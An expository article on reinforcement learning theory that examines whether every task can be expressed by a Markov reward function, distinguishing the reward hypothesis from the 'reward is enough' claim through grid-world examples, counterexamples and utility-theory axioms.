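# Whether every task has a suitable reward function, and whether reward is enough for learning

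## Rewards, tasks and the claims at issue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, such as a board game, a factory or a conversation, and after each action it receives one number, the reward. The agent is not shown the correct action. It compares the rewards that follow different actions and shifts towards whatever brings the largest total over time. Engineers have used this method to train walking robots, very strong chess and Go programs and, more recently, large language models.

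People often confuse two claims about reward. The first is that a rule for assigning rewards can express any task. The second is that an agent that maximises a well-chosen reward will learn whatever the task demands. The claims need different evidence, and a person can accept either one and reject the other. A toy example can introduce most of the terms needed to distinguish them.

### A small grid world

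In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask what a task is, using an example from Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook. The example is a grid four cells wide and three high, with a wall, a fire and a goal. Suppose the agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the top-right corner with the fire directly below it, and the wall fills the second cell of the middle row.

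The agent's *state* is the cell it stands in. Its *actions* are moving north, south, east or west, and a move into the wall or off the grid leaves it where it was. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, so here it can be drawn as an arrow in every cell. The *reward function* gives the agent one number for each step. Here that number is +1 for entering the goal, −1 for entering the fire and 0 for every other move. The run, or episode, ends at the goal or in the fire.

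What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the total reward over time. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, usually write it with a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that reaches the goal on its fifth move has a return of $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows that policy. If the policy takes the shortest route, the cell beside the goal has value 1 and the cell before it has value 0.9. If the floor were slippery, the agent would maximise its expected return, which is the average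 over all the ways its moves might turn out, weighted by their probabilities.

The table shows how a reward function ranks four behaviours by their returns, calculated from the formula. The last column gives the returns after adding 0.2 to every reward.

| Behaviour, from the start cell | Return | Return with 0.2 added to each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in five moves | 0.66 | 1.48 |
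| Reaches the goal in seven moves | 0.53 | 1.57 |
| Stays in the start cell for ever | 0 | 2.00 |
| Walks into the fire in four moves | −0.73 | −0.04 |

The small bonus would be harmless in a task that never ends, because adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state and leaves all comparisons unchanged. Sutton and Barto set this as an exercise, then ask what happens when episodes can end. In the grid, the bonus makes a long episode worth more than reaching the goal, so the best of the four behaviours is now to do nothing.

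A state has the *Markov property* if it includes everything about the past that affects the future. In this grid, the agent's cell is enough. If a locked door blocks the goal and the key is in another cell, the agent's cell is no longer enough, because what happens at the door depends on whether the agent has picked up the key. Adding that fact to the state (*state augmentation*) restores the property. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state. It is the usual kind in reinforcement learning, and most proofs about what rewards can express concern it.

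Four further terms come up throughout:

- A *sparse* reward arrives rarely, often only on success, like the +1 at the goal.
- A *dense* reward gives feedback on most steps, as when a walking robot earns reward at each moment in proportion to its forward motion.
- A *verifiable* reward comes from an automatic check, such as a matching answer to a sum or a program that passes its tests.
- A *prior* is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses or behaviours before it has seen any evidence from the task.

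The density of rewards is relevant to a distinction that Abel and colleagues take from earlier work, between using reward to define the task and using it as "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task. A designer who rewards the grid agent for each step towards the goal is laying bread crumbs, and may change the task by accident. Sutton and Barto warn against this. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, might find a way to capture them but lose the game. In their view, the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, and knowledge of how to achieve it belongs in the agent's initial policy or value estimates, which form its prior.

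### Four questions

When someone says that reward suffices for a task, they may be answering any of these questions:

1. Does a reward function exist that expresses the task?
2. Can someone find it and write it down?
3. Would maximising it require the abilities that we want the agent to have?
4. Will a real learner get there with a feasible amount of experience?

Answering yes to one of these questions settles very little about the others. In another of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a designer gives a robot a reward of +1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and then finds that the robot is not getting any better at escaping. Every run that ends in escape has a return of exactly 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward does not favor faster escapes. A suitable reward function does exist, since a reward of −1 for each step would work, but the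 designer failed to find it among many that looked right.

The abilities an agent needs to earn high reward depend at least as much on the environment as on the reward function. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi, received 0 until the last move of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. With the same rule, noughts and crosses would require almost no skill. In the grid world, a perfect agent needs only nine correct arrows, and having them would not show that it can plan or perceive.

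The fourth question depends on the difference between the best policy and the policy a learner ends up with. In backgammon, the reward is trivial to write and an optimal policy provably exists, but the game has about $10^{20}$ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its equations exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Full knowledge of the rules does not help much either, since a person can know how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Practical learners therefore approximate, and how well they do so depends on computing power, memory, the amount of experience and the prior. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) are about as optimistic about reward as anyone in the field, but in *Reward is enough* they accept that some knowledge has to come before experience. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before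 it has had a chance to learn what lions do. They also say that an agent cannot learn over long or endless streams of experience without intermediate feedback.

### Two hypotheses with similar names

The standard formulation of the claim about expressing tasks is the *reward hypothesis*. It covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", and holds that each of these can be "well thought of" as an attempt to maximise the expected "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and its cumulative sum is the return. "Scalar" means that the signal is a single number, so cleanliness, speed and safety must all be combined into one number before the agent receives it. "Well thought of" is loose, and anyone who wants to prove or refute the hypothesis must first make it precise.

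The wording is usually credited to Richard Sutton. Taha dates it to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, an account of a conference session at which Sutton discussed the idea. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) also credit Sutton in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and cite a text of his from 2004, but their slides for the same work credit the quotation to both Sutton and the computer scientist Michael Littman. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the hypothesis among the assumptions that have shaped the whole field.

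Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, which may be part of why the two claims get confused. The *reward-is-enough hypothesis* is that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues warn readers not to confuse it with the older reward hypothesis. They write that the older hypothesis is about whether rewards can represent all goals, while theirs is about the abilities that arise implicitly when an agent pursues any one such goal. Bowling and colleagues make the same distinction and address only the older hypothesis.

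Neither hypothesis entails the other. If no reward function can express some task, the reward hypothesis, read strictly, is false. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis could still be true, because it requires only that some reward in a rich enough environment demands intelligence. Even if every task had a reward function, it would not follow that maximising any such function requires language or social skill, still less that a learner starting from nothing would acquire these in a reasonable time.

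In conversation, it is easy to miss the step from the reward hypothesis to the claim that reward is enough. In a debate published by AIhub, a speaker named Hanson asked Sutton whether his position was that an agent attempting to maximise reward in some general context "will become generally intelligent". Sutton answered that this was "not unfair", and added that intelligence is just the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. That definition, which comes from John McCarthy, connects the two claims. Bowling and colleagues spell out the inference that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and all goals are rewards to maximise, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. The argument is valid, but "solving reinforcement learning" includes the entire problem of how a real agent comes to maximise a reward, which the reward hypothesis does not address.

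### What counts as a task

Whether every task has a suitable reward function depends on what counts as a task. Abel and colleagues separate choosing a task from expressing it as a reward function. They imagine a designer, Alice, who first decides what she wants a learner, Bob, to do, in whatever terms she likes, and only then looks for a reward function that would lead him to do it. In this account, reward is a language for conveying tasks, and the question is which tasks it can convey.

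If Alice wants one particular policy, with a definite action for each state, a suitable reward function always exists. Skalse and Abate (2024) give the construction in an appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. The reward is 0 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it takes any other. Following the policy throughout is therefore optimal, because it gives a return of 0, while even one departure gives a return below 0 that later rewards can't make up, since none are positive. The proof assumes nothing about the environment and works for any such policy, sensible or absurd.

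A more natural version gives a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other. This adds 1 to every reward, which makes no difference in a discounted task that never ends, but it does matter in the grid world, where the episode ends at the goal. Suppose the prescribed policy is the five-move route to the goal. An agent that follows it receives a reward of 1 five times, for a return of about 4.10. Another agent takes the first four steps, turns back one cell short of the goal, and moves between the last two cells forever, receiving 1 on every second move. Its return is about 6.55, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal. Giving 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other fixes this.

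With that repair the construction is correct, but it is almost useless for learning. To write the reward, Alice must already know the right action in every state. For the grid, that means nine arrows. For backgammon, it means a table with about $10^{20}$ entries, and if she had the table she could give it to Bob and skip the learning. The reward would contain all the knowledge of how to play, which Sutton and Barto say it should not. A reward of +1 for winning is also a reward function for backgammon, but it contains none of that knowledge, so Bob would have to discover it all. Silver and colleagues concede that a reward chosen for the purpose can encode any behaviour. They describe their own hypothesis as "much stronger" because the abilities are supposed to arise without anyone having specified them. Bowling and colleagues have a related objection to treating goals as behaviours at all,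 which is that if the goal is simply a policy, intelligence is needed only to carry it out.

Specifying a single policy also leaves out much of what people usually want. In Abel and colleagues' grid example, the task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't rank the others, so an agent that walks straight into the fire counts as no worse than one that idles in the start cell. Most people would say the fire is worse. Skalse and Abate add that in a complex environment such as robotics, the learner will hardly ever find the best policy, so the reward needs to correctly rank the imperfect policies the learner might produce. They therefore treat a task as an ordering of all policies, and say a reward function expresses the task only if it puts the policies' expected returns in that order. Abel and colleagues allow a task to be an ordering of policies, a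 set of acceptable policies, or an ordering of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions.

On any of these readings, a suitable reward function is no longer guaranteed to exist. The grid has nine cells in which the agent chooses among four moves, so there are $4^9$, or 262,144, deterministic policies to rank. A Markov reward function for this grid consists of 36 numbers, one for each pair of cell and move. Every policy's return is a weighted sum of these 36 numbers, so Alice cannot raise one policy in the ranking without moving many others.

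## Proofs by counterexample: tasks that no reward function expresses

A reward function for the grid consists of 36 numbers, and varying them cannot produce every ranking of the grid's 262,144 policies. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of their three notions of a task, some environment contains a task that no Markov reward function expresses.

The theorem shows only that such cases exist. In an environment with a single state, for example, Alice can express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 0 for each acceptable action and −1 for the rest. The important questions are which tasks reward functions can't express, why they can't, and whether anyone would want those tasks.

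### What Alice may ask for

Abel and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that the discount factor comes with the environment, and that Bob's policies involve no randomness. They judge a policy by its value in the start state, and they ignore whether a reward function would help Bob learn. Under these assumptions, each notion of a task sets a precise condition on the reward:

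- For a *set of acceptable policies*, the strict condition is that all the acceptable policies are optimal and every other policy is worse. A looser condition lets the acceptable policies differ in value, so long as each one beats every unacceptable one.
- For an *ordering of policies*, the values must agree with every comparison Alice makes. She may leave some pairs of policies uncompared.
- For an *ordering of trajectories*, the returns of particular sequences of steps must agree with her comparisons. Alice could ask Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach some halfway point within twenty.

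### A different action in each state

The central counterexample uses only two states, left and right, and two actions, $a$ and $b$. Bob starts on the left, and either action takes him to the other state, so he alternates forever. Alice wants him to use a different action in each state, but she doesn't mind which action he uses where. Of the four policies, she accepts $ab$ ($a$ on the left, $b$ on the right) and $ba$, and she rejects $aa$ and $bb$.

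Bob's actions have no effect on where he goes, so he is on the left at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on under every policy. If he always takes action $i$ there, those visits contribute a fixed amount $x_i$ to the value of his policy. If he always takes action $j$ on the right, those visits contribute $y_j$:

$$x_i = \frac{R(\text{left}, i)}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad y_j = \frac{\gamma\, R(\text{right}, j)}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad V_{ij} = x_i + y_j$$

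Each acceptable policy has to beat each unacceptable one. Two of these requirements are enough to cause trouble:

$$x_a + y_b > x_a + y_a$$
$$x_b + y_a > x_b + y_b$$

Adding them gives a strict inequality with $x_a + x_b + y_a + y_b$ on both sides, so no choice of rewards can satisfy both. The first inequality requires $b$ to be worth more than $a$ on the right, and the second requires the reverse. Alice wants the better action on the right to depend on what Bob does on the left, but a Markov reward cannot express that dependence.

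Abel and colleagues add that no reward function can express the task, whatever the discount factor and however the actions move Bob around. The reason is a standard fact that they use elsewhere in the paper. Any policy can be made optimal by changing the action in one state at a time, without its value ever falling. To get from $ab$ to $ba$ this way, Bob must pass through $aa$ or $bb$, which would then be at least as good as an acceptable policy. If $ab$ and $ba$ are both optimal to begin with, both actions are optimal in both states, so the unacceptable policies are optimal too.

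For the same reason, no Markov reward expresses the more natural task "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is just the agent's cell. Skalse and Abate give a general rule. Ignoring states that the agent never visits, a set of policies can be exactly the optimal set only if each state has a set of allowed actions and the optimal policies are all those that choose only allowed actions. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then so is going north in some cells and east in others. The rule also excludes tasks that require randomness, so no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

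The answer can also depend on how strictly Alice defines "acceptable". Suppose she accepts $aa$, $ab$ and $ba$ and rejects only $bb$. A reward of 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ meets the looser condition, since $bb$ comes last. No reward function meets the strict condition, because the three acceptable policies are equal only if $x_a = x_b$ and $y_a = y_b$, and then $bb$ ties with them.

Abel and colleagues' other counterexample is less troubling. Suppose Bob starts in the left state and can never reach the right one, and Alice accepts only the policy that takes $b$ on the left and $a$ on the right. A policy that takes $b$ in both states has the same value as the accepted policy under every reward function, because the two differ only in a state Bob never visits. No reward function therefore expresses Alice's task, but she would never see the difference between the two policies. If she cares about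 the right-hand state, she can start some of Bob's runs there, and then a reward function can separate the policies. In the alternating version, by contrast, all four policies lead to visibly different behaviour.

### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that there is none. It starts from $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, the number of times that policy $\pi$ is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$, where an occasion at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$ instead of 1. These numbers are the weights in the sum that gives the policy's value:

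$$V_\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

If Alice knows how the environment works, she can calculate $\rho_\pi$ for any policy, so the rewards are the only unknowns. Her demand that one policy beat another then becomes a linear inequality in the rewards. Finding rewards that satisfy many such inequalities is a *linear programming* problem, which standard software solves quickly. The software finds the largest margin $\varepsilon$ by which the acceptable policies can beat the others. If that margin is positive, it also returns a reward function that achieves it. In the alternating task, adding the two inequalities with the margin included gives $2\varepsilon \le 0$. The margin cannot be positive, so the procedure reports that no suitable reward function exists.

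For a set of acceptable policies, Alice only needs to compare each one with its neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from it in a single state. With one acceptable policy in the grid, that means 27 comparisons (nine cells with three other moves each) instead of 262,143. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and of the task description. This helps less when Alice wants to rank every policy, because the description itself then has 262,144 entries. She also needs to know how likely each action is to lead to each state, which a reinforcement learner normally has to discover.

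The procedure relies on a continuous range of possible rewards. When the rewards must come from a finite set, such as 0 and 1, Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable function exists is *NP-hard*, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Their proof turns logic puzzles into reward-design problems. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of end states, and Alice's requirements force exactly one of the pair to have reward 1. Further requirements represent the conditions in the puzzle, so a fast way to choose the rewards would also solve the puzzles quickly.

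Another of their theorems concerns tasks that Bob must perform in more than one environment. Suppose there are two states, left and right. In environment X, action $a$ leaves Bob where he is and $b$ moves him to the other state, while in environment Y the effects are swapped. Bob starts in either state with equal probability, and Alice wants him to take $a$ on the left and $b$ on the right. In X, this policy takes Bob to the left and keeps him there, so a reward of +1 for being on the left and −1 for being on the right expresses the task. In Y, it takes him to the right and keeps him there, so the signs have to be reversed. Each environment has a suitable reward, but no reward based on the state alone works in both.

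Abel and colleagues take the theorem to mean that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will be in. Their example does not quite support that, because it works only if the reward does not depend on actions. A reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for the other would express this task in both X and Y. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they do not construct one. If Alice has a finite list of environments Bob might face, she can combine the inequalities from all of them and use linear programming to find a single reward function that works in every one, if such a function exists.

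### How common the failures are

Abel and colleagues ran their test on random tasks in small environments to see whether inexpressible tasks are rare. By default, an environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and transition probabilities chosen at random and then fixed. Such an environment has 81 policies, and each task counted two of them as acceptable. They then varied the environment or the kind of set. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and measured the fraction that some Markov reward could express.

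In nearly all the settings, some of the tasks were inexpressible. The fraction that a reward could express fell as the number of acceptable policies rose and as those policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues call the second trend the most striking. Skalse and Abate's menu rule suggests why, since a reward that makes two policies optimal also makes all their mixtures optimal. The number of mixtures rises from none when the two policies differ in one state to 14 when they differ in all four. A reward could express the task more often under the looser condition for acceptability than under the strict one. Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

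The experiment is good evidence that failures also occur outside specially built examples. It doesn't measure how often designers will encounter them, because two policies drawn at random from 81 are unlikely to define a task anybody wants.

In another experiment, Abel and colleagues used the procedure to design a reward and then trained agents on it. They used the grid with the fire, but made it slippery, so that 35% of moves went off at a right angle to the intended direction. Alice accepted two extremely cautious policies. Under either one, an agent beside the fire never tries to move directly past it, but chooses a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it along. Over 50 repetitions, agents trained on the designed reward soon learned one of the acceptable policies. Agents trained on the usual +1 and −1 learned policies that did not quite match, because that reward makes somewhat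 different behaviour optimal. Abel and colleagues say the fast learning is unsurprising, given how much knowledge of the desired behaviour went into the designed reward.

### Several objectives at once

The two-state task is artificial, so a defender of reward might doubt that its failure matters in practice. Skalse and Abate look at kinds of task that designers do want, starting with those that involve several objectives. Suppose that Bob has $k$ reward functions, perhaps one each for cleanliness, speed and safety, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the $i$th of them. Alice ranks the policies by some rule that uses only these $k$ expected returns. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward function produces her ranking, then a weighted sum does:

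$$R(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + \cdots + w_k R_k(s,a)$$

A reward function can therefore express only rules that are equivalent to giving each objective a fixed weight. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot express rules that put safety first and use speed only to break ties, judge a policy by its worst score, count how many targets a policy meets, or maximise profit subject to a minimum level of safety.

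A single decision shows the difficulty. Bob has time to clean either the kitchen or the bathroom, and each room has its own reward function. Cleaning the kitchen gives expected returns of (1, 0), cleaning the bathroom gives (0, 1), and tossing a coin to decide gives (½, ½). If Alice ranks policies by the lower of their two returns, she ranks the coin toss first. But if the two rewards are combined with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the coin toss is worth $(w_1 + w_2)/2$, which is the average of the other two values and can't exceed both. Equal weights make the coin toss optimal, but only in a tie with always cleaning the kitchen and always cleaning the bathroom.

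So how much the theorem rules out depends on what counts as expressing a task. Equal weights are enough in this example if Alice only needs her preferred policy to be among the best, but no weights work if she needs to capture her whole ranking, as Skalse and Abate require. Preferring the coin toss to both of its outcomes also violates an axiom of rational choice that Bowling and colleagues need for their result about which goals rewards can express.

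Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if a group and its members all rank gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, the separate reward functions take the place of the members. Skalse and Abate also cite Vamplew and colleagues, who argue more broadly that single-number rewards miss important aspects of intelligence.

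### Avoiding risk

Someone might prefer a sure return of 5 to a gamble that returns 11 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, so an ordinary reinforcement learner takes it. Economists usually describe such caution with a *utility function* that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. With the square root, the sure option has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66.

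If this were Bob's only decision, Alice could replace each payoff with its square root. Over many decisions, the square root has to apply to the total, which is not the same as adding the square roots of the individual payoffs. The next table shows the expected utility of each option for an agent that has already earned either 0 or 100, ignoring discounting.

| Earned so far | Take the sure 5 | Take the gamble |
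|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 10.25 | 10.27 |

The agent should take the guaranteed 5 if it has earned nothing so far, but gamble if it has already earned 100. If the state does not record past earnings, no Markov reward can produce both choices.

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about returns. Suppose that two Markov reward functions put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and that the discount factor is at least 0.5. Their returns must then be related by a straight line:

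$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a, \qquad b > 0$$

Taking the square root preserves the order of the returns but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so no Markov reward's return can equal the square root of another's, unless that other return never varies. The same is true of the other standard utility functions for risk aversion. Skalse and Abate do not know whether the condition on the discount factor is necessary, though in practice designers almost always set the discount factor above 0.5.

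The theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, including those that are impossible in a given environment, so particular environments can be exceptions. If the environment is shaped like a tree, with only one path to each state, a Markov reward can reproduce any transformation of the return, because the state identifies everything that has happened, including the reward the agent has received. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because Alice would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write the reward, and the reward would not work in other environments. But any environment can be made more like a tree by adding a record of the past to its states.

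### Adding memory to the state

Abel and colleagues' counterexamples depend on the reward being Markov, and they anticipate the reply that it could depend on history instead. They respond that they were studying environments whose states are already given, and that a reward based on history raises the question of whether the states must change too. In a 2022 summary, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, they suggest using their procedure to detect when a state description is too poor for the task. They studied history-dependent reward the same year, with other colleagues, in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*.

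A reward function can express the alternating two-state task if the state includes Bob's last action. He then gets a reward of 1 whenever he switches actions, and 0 otherwise. Since he alternates between the states, switching at every step means always using one action on the left and the other on the right. Policies $ab$ and $ba$ therefore have a value of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, while $aa$ and $bb$ have a value of 0. Including the last move in the state also makes "always move in the same direction" expressible, with a reward of 0 for repeating that move and −1 for changing it.

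Other tasks need a record of progress. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an office where an agent receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three subtasks in the right order. A small counter can track how many subtasks the agent has completed, which cannot be determined from its position. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) argues that such tasks are "more the norm" in practice than Markovian ones.

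To express risk aversion, the state must include Bob's total earnings so far. Alice can then set the reward at each step to the increase in his utility, which is the square root of his new total minus the square root of his old one. These rewards add up to the square root of his final total, so an agent that maximises their expected sum has exactly the cautious preferences she wanted. (Discounting complicates the formula.) Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point to 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on "stock augmented" decision-making, which can handle goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

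Adding memory gives Bob a larger problem to solve. Remembering the last move in the grid turns nine states into as many as 37, and the number of policies rises from 262,144 to about $10^{22}$. Keeping a running total over 100 steps that each earn 0 or 1 can multiply the number of states by up to 101. Keeping the entire history enlarges the problem far more, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Abel and colleagues therefore doubt that completely general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

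Someone also has to decide what Bob should remember. An algorithm in *Rewarding Behaviors* constructs the extra states automatically, but it starts from a formal description of the histories that deserve reward. If Bob has to learn what to remember, the relevant event may lie arbitrarily far in the past, with no reward in between to indicate that it mattered. According to *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023), recurrent neural networks are the standard tool for this, but they need a lot of data and are difficult to tune. An alternative is to give the agent hand-designed symbols for the events that matter, which again relies on human knowledge of the task.

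The method in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* lies between these approaches. The agent tries out sequences of actions, builds a small machine that predicts the rewards, and acts on it until a reward differs from the prediction, then returns to experimenting. *Enabling Markovian representations under imperfect information* (2022) shows by counterexample that the usual ways of adding memory no longer guarantee optimal behaviour when the agent cannot observe the full state, and presents an extension that does.

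Memory does not help with the coin toss between the kitchen and the bathroom. In every run under the coin-toss policy, Bob cleans either the kitchen or the bathroom, so the expected return of tossing the coin is the average of whatever numbers Alice attaches to those two histories. Skalse and Abate's theorem about weighted sums still applies when memory is added to the environment, so a reward function still cannot express a rule that combines *expected* returns in a non-linear way. If Alice instead wants Bob to balance the two rooms within each run, over a week of cleaning, a record of what he has cleaned so far is enough for a reward function to express the task.

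### Changing the form of the objective

Alice could also keep the states as they are and set constraints instead of a single quantity to maximise. In the alternating task, she could require the discounted number of times Bob takes $a$ to be at least $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, and require the same for $b$. Policies $ab$ and $ba$ meet both constraints, while $aa$ never takes $b$ and $bb$ never takes $a$. These two constraints on expected returns pick out a set of policies that no Markov reward can. According to Skalse and Abate, Miura proved in 2022 that constraints are strictly more expressive than Markov rewards for separating acceptable policies from unacceptable ones.

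Abel and Ho think of reward as one of several notations for goals. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order. The notations they list as more expressive than Markov reward include risk-sensitive, constrained and lexicographic objectives, and *satisficing*, which aims for a result that is good enough. One advantage of Markov reward is that it makes computation easy, since an agent can calculate a state's value from the values of the states that follow it.

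An agent can therefore sometimes learn a task that no reward function expresses. Skalse and Abate discuss several objectives for which algorithms already exist, and suggest a general approach for any objective that varies smoothly with the expected returns. The agent would estimate each return separately, then adjust its policy in whatever direction improves the objective. This is still reinforcement learning in a broad sense and still uses rewards, but the agent no longer maximises the expected sum of one reward signal, which is what the reward hypothesis is about.

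### Tasks about what the agent could do

Skalse and Abate call their last class of tasks *modal*, after the philosophers' term for facts about what is possible or necessary. For example, Alice might tell Bob that he should always be *able* to return to the start. He never has to go back, but he must avoid places he couldn't return from. Skalse and Abate model such tasks with a reward that depends on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action.

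In any one environment, an ordinary reward function can express the task. If the grid has a one-way door, Alice can work out which cells lie beyond it and give −1 for entering them. Skalse and Abate prove that this is always possible, by filling in the environment's transition probabilities. They also prove that no ordinary reward function expresses the task in all environments, unless the task never depended on what was possible. For example, if the door later opens from both sides, Alice's −1 penalizes a harmless route.

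A defender of the reward hypothesis could reply that Bob lives in only one environment, and that a suitable reward exists there. That is a fair reply about existence, but Skalse and Abate's complaint is about writing the reward down. Alice has to identify every state from which Bob could not return, whereas reinforcement learning is meant to let an agent pursue a task in an environment that nobody has mapped. Such tasks also arise in practice. A designer who trains a robot in an imperfect simulation may want it to keep away from places where danger is close, in case the real world is riskier than the simulation.

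Memory doesn't help, because Bob's history doesn't contain the missing information. Suppose two copies of the grid differ only in whether the door opens from the far side. When Bob first walks through it, his state, action and whole history are the same in both copies. Any reward calculated from them must therefore also be the same, but the task requires a penalty in only one copy. Bob could find out which copy he is in by trying the door from the far side, but by then he may be trapped.

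Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which Bob learns what is possible as he goes. Alongside his main task, he estimates the value $V_{\text{return}}$ of a second task, getting back to the start, which has its own reward of 1 for arriving there. His main reward then becomes

$$R(s,a,s') \cdot \tanh\big(V_{\text{return}}(s')\big)$$

The second factor is 0 when return is impossible, so Bob gets no reward for a step that would strand him. Alice no longer has to list the dangerous cells, but the reward Bob receives during training depends on his own estimates and changes as they improve. Skalse and Abate expect the method to find an optimal policy in small problems if Bob keeps exploring, and they leave implementing and testing it to later work. They worry that Bob might spend most of his time where the main reward is high and be slow to learn which places he can return from.

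## Proofs from axioms: which goals can be written as a reward

A counterexample shows that reward can't express one particular task. Bowling and colleagues instead list five conditions on a goal and prove that a Markov reward function can express the goal if and only if all five hold. Anyone who thinks that some goal can't be written as a reward has to say which condition it breaks, and the question is then whether a sensible goal may break that condition.

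### Goals as preferences over histories

A *history* is the sequence of everything Bob observes and does. Each step consists of one observation and one action, and is called a *transition*. Alice's goal consists of her preferences between histories. Luck and Bob's random choices affect which history occurs, so her preferences must also cover *distributions* over histories, such as a 90% chance that dinner is ready by seven and a 10% chance that it burns. The notation $A \succsim B$ means Alice likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means she is indifferent between them.

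Alice states these preferences over histories without referring to the environment, which limits the histories Bob can bring about. She prefers one policy to another if, for every $n$ beyond some point, she prefers the distribution over histories that it produces after $n$ steps. This rule works for tasks with a deadline and for tasks that never end.

This definition of a goal excludes some of the earlier counterexamples. Two policies that differ only in a state Bob never visits produce the same histories, so Alice cannot prefer one to the other. Skalse and Abate's task of always being *able* to return to the start is also not a goal in this sense, because a history includes only what happened, not what else was possible.

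### Four axioms of rational choice

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who stated them in the 1940s in their work on game theory. Bowling and colleagues illustrate them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

- *Completeness.* Given any two distributions, Alice prefers one or is indifferent. She may like an apple and a banana equally, but she may not lack a view.
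- *Transitivity.* If she likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, then she likes an apple at least as much as chocolate.
- *Independence.* Suppose one coin gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and another coin with the same odds gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. If Alice prefers apples to bananas, she prefers the first coin, whatever the odds of heads (unless they are zero).
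- *Continuity.* If she ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, then some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.

Independence is the least obvious of these axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend it by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, Alice gets chocolate either way. If it shows heads, she is better off having chosen the apple.

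Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function* $u$, one number for each outcome, such that Alice always prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility. The proof builds the function by finding gambles that she likes exactly as much as each outcome. Suppose the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. If Alice is indifferent between a banana and a 70% chance of an apple (with chocolate otherwise), the banana gets 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such a percentage exists, and independence justifies averaging the utilities when outcomes are uncertain. The scale is arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 3 would not change her preferences.

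### A reward that depends on the past

With histories as the outcomes, the four axioms are already enough for a reward of some kind. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and write $h \cdot t$ for a history $h$ followed by a transition $t$. The reward for $t$ is the change it makes to the utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

When Bob adds up these rewards over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history. An agent that maximises the expected total therefore has exactly Alice's preferences. The square-root rewards for risk aversion work the same way.

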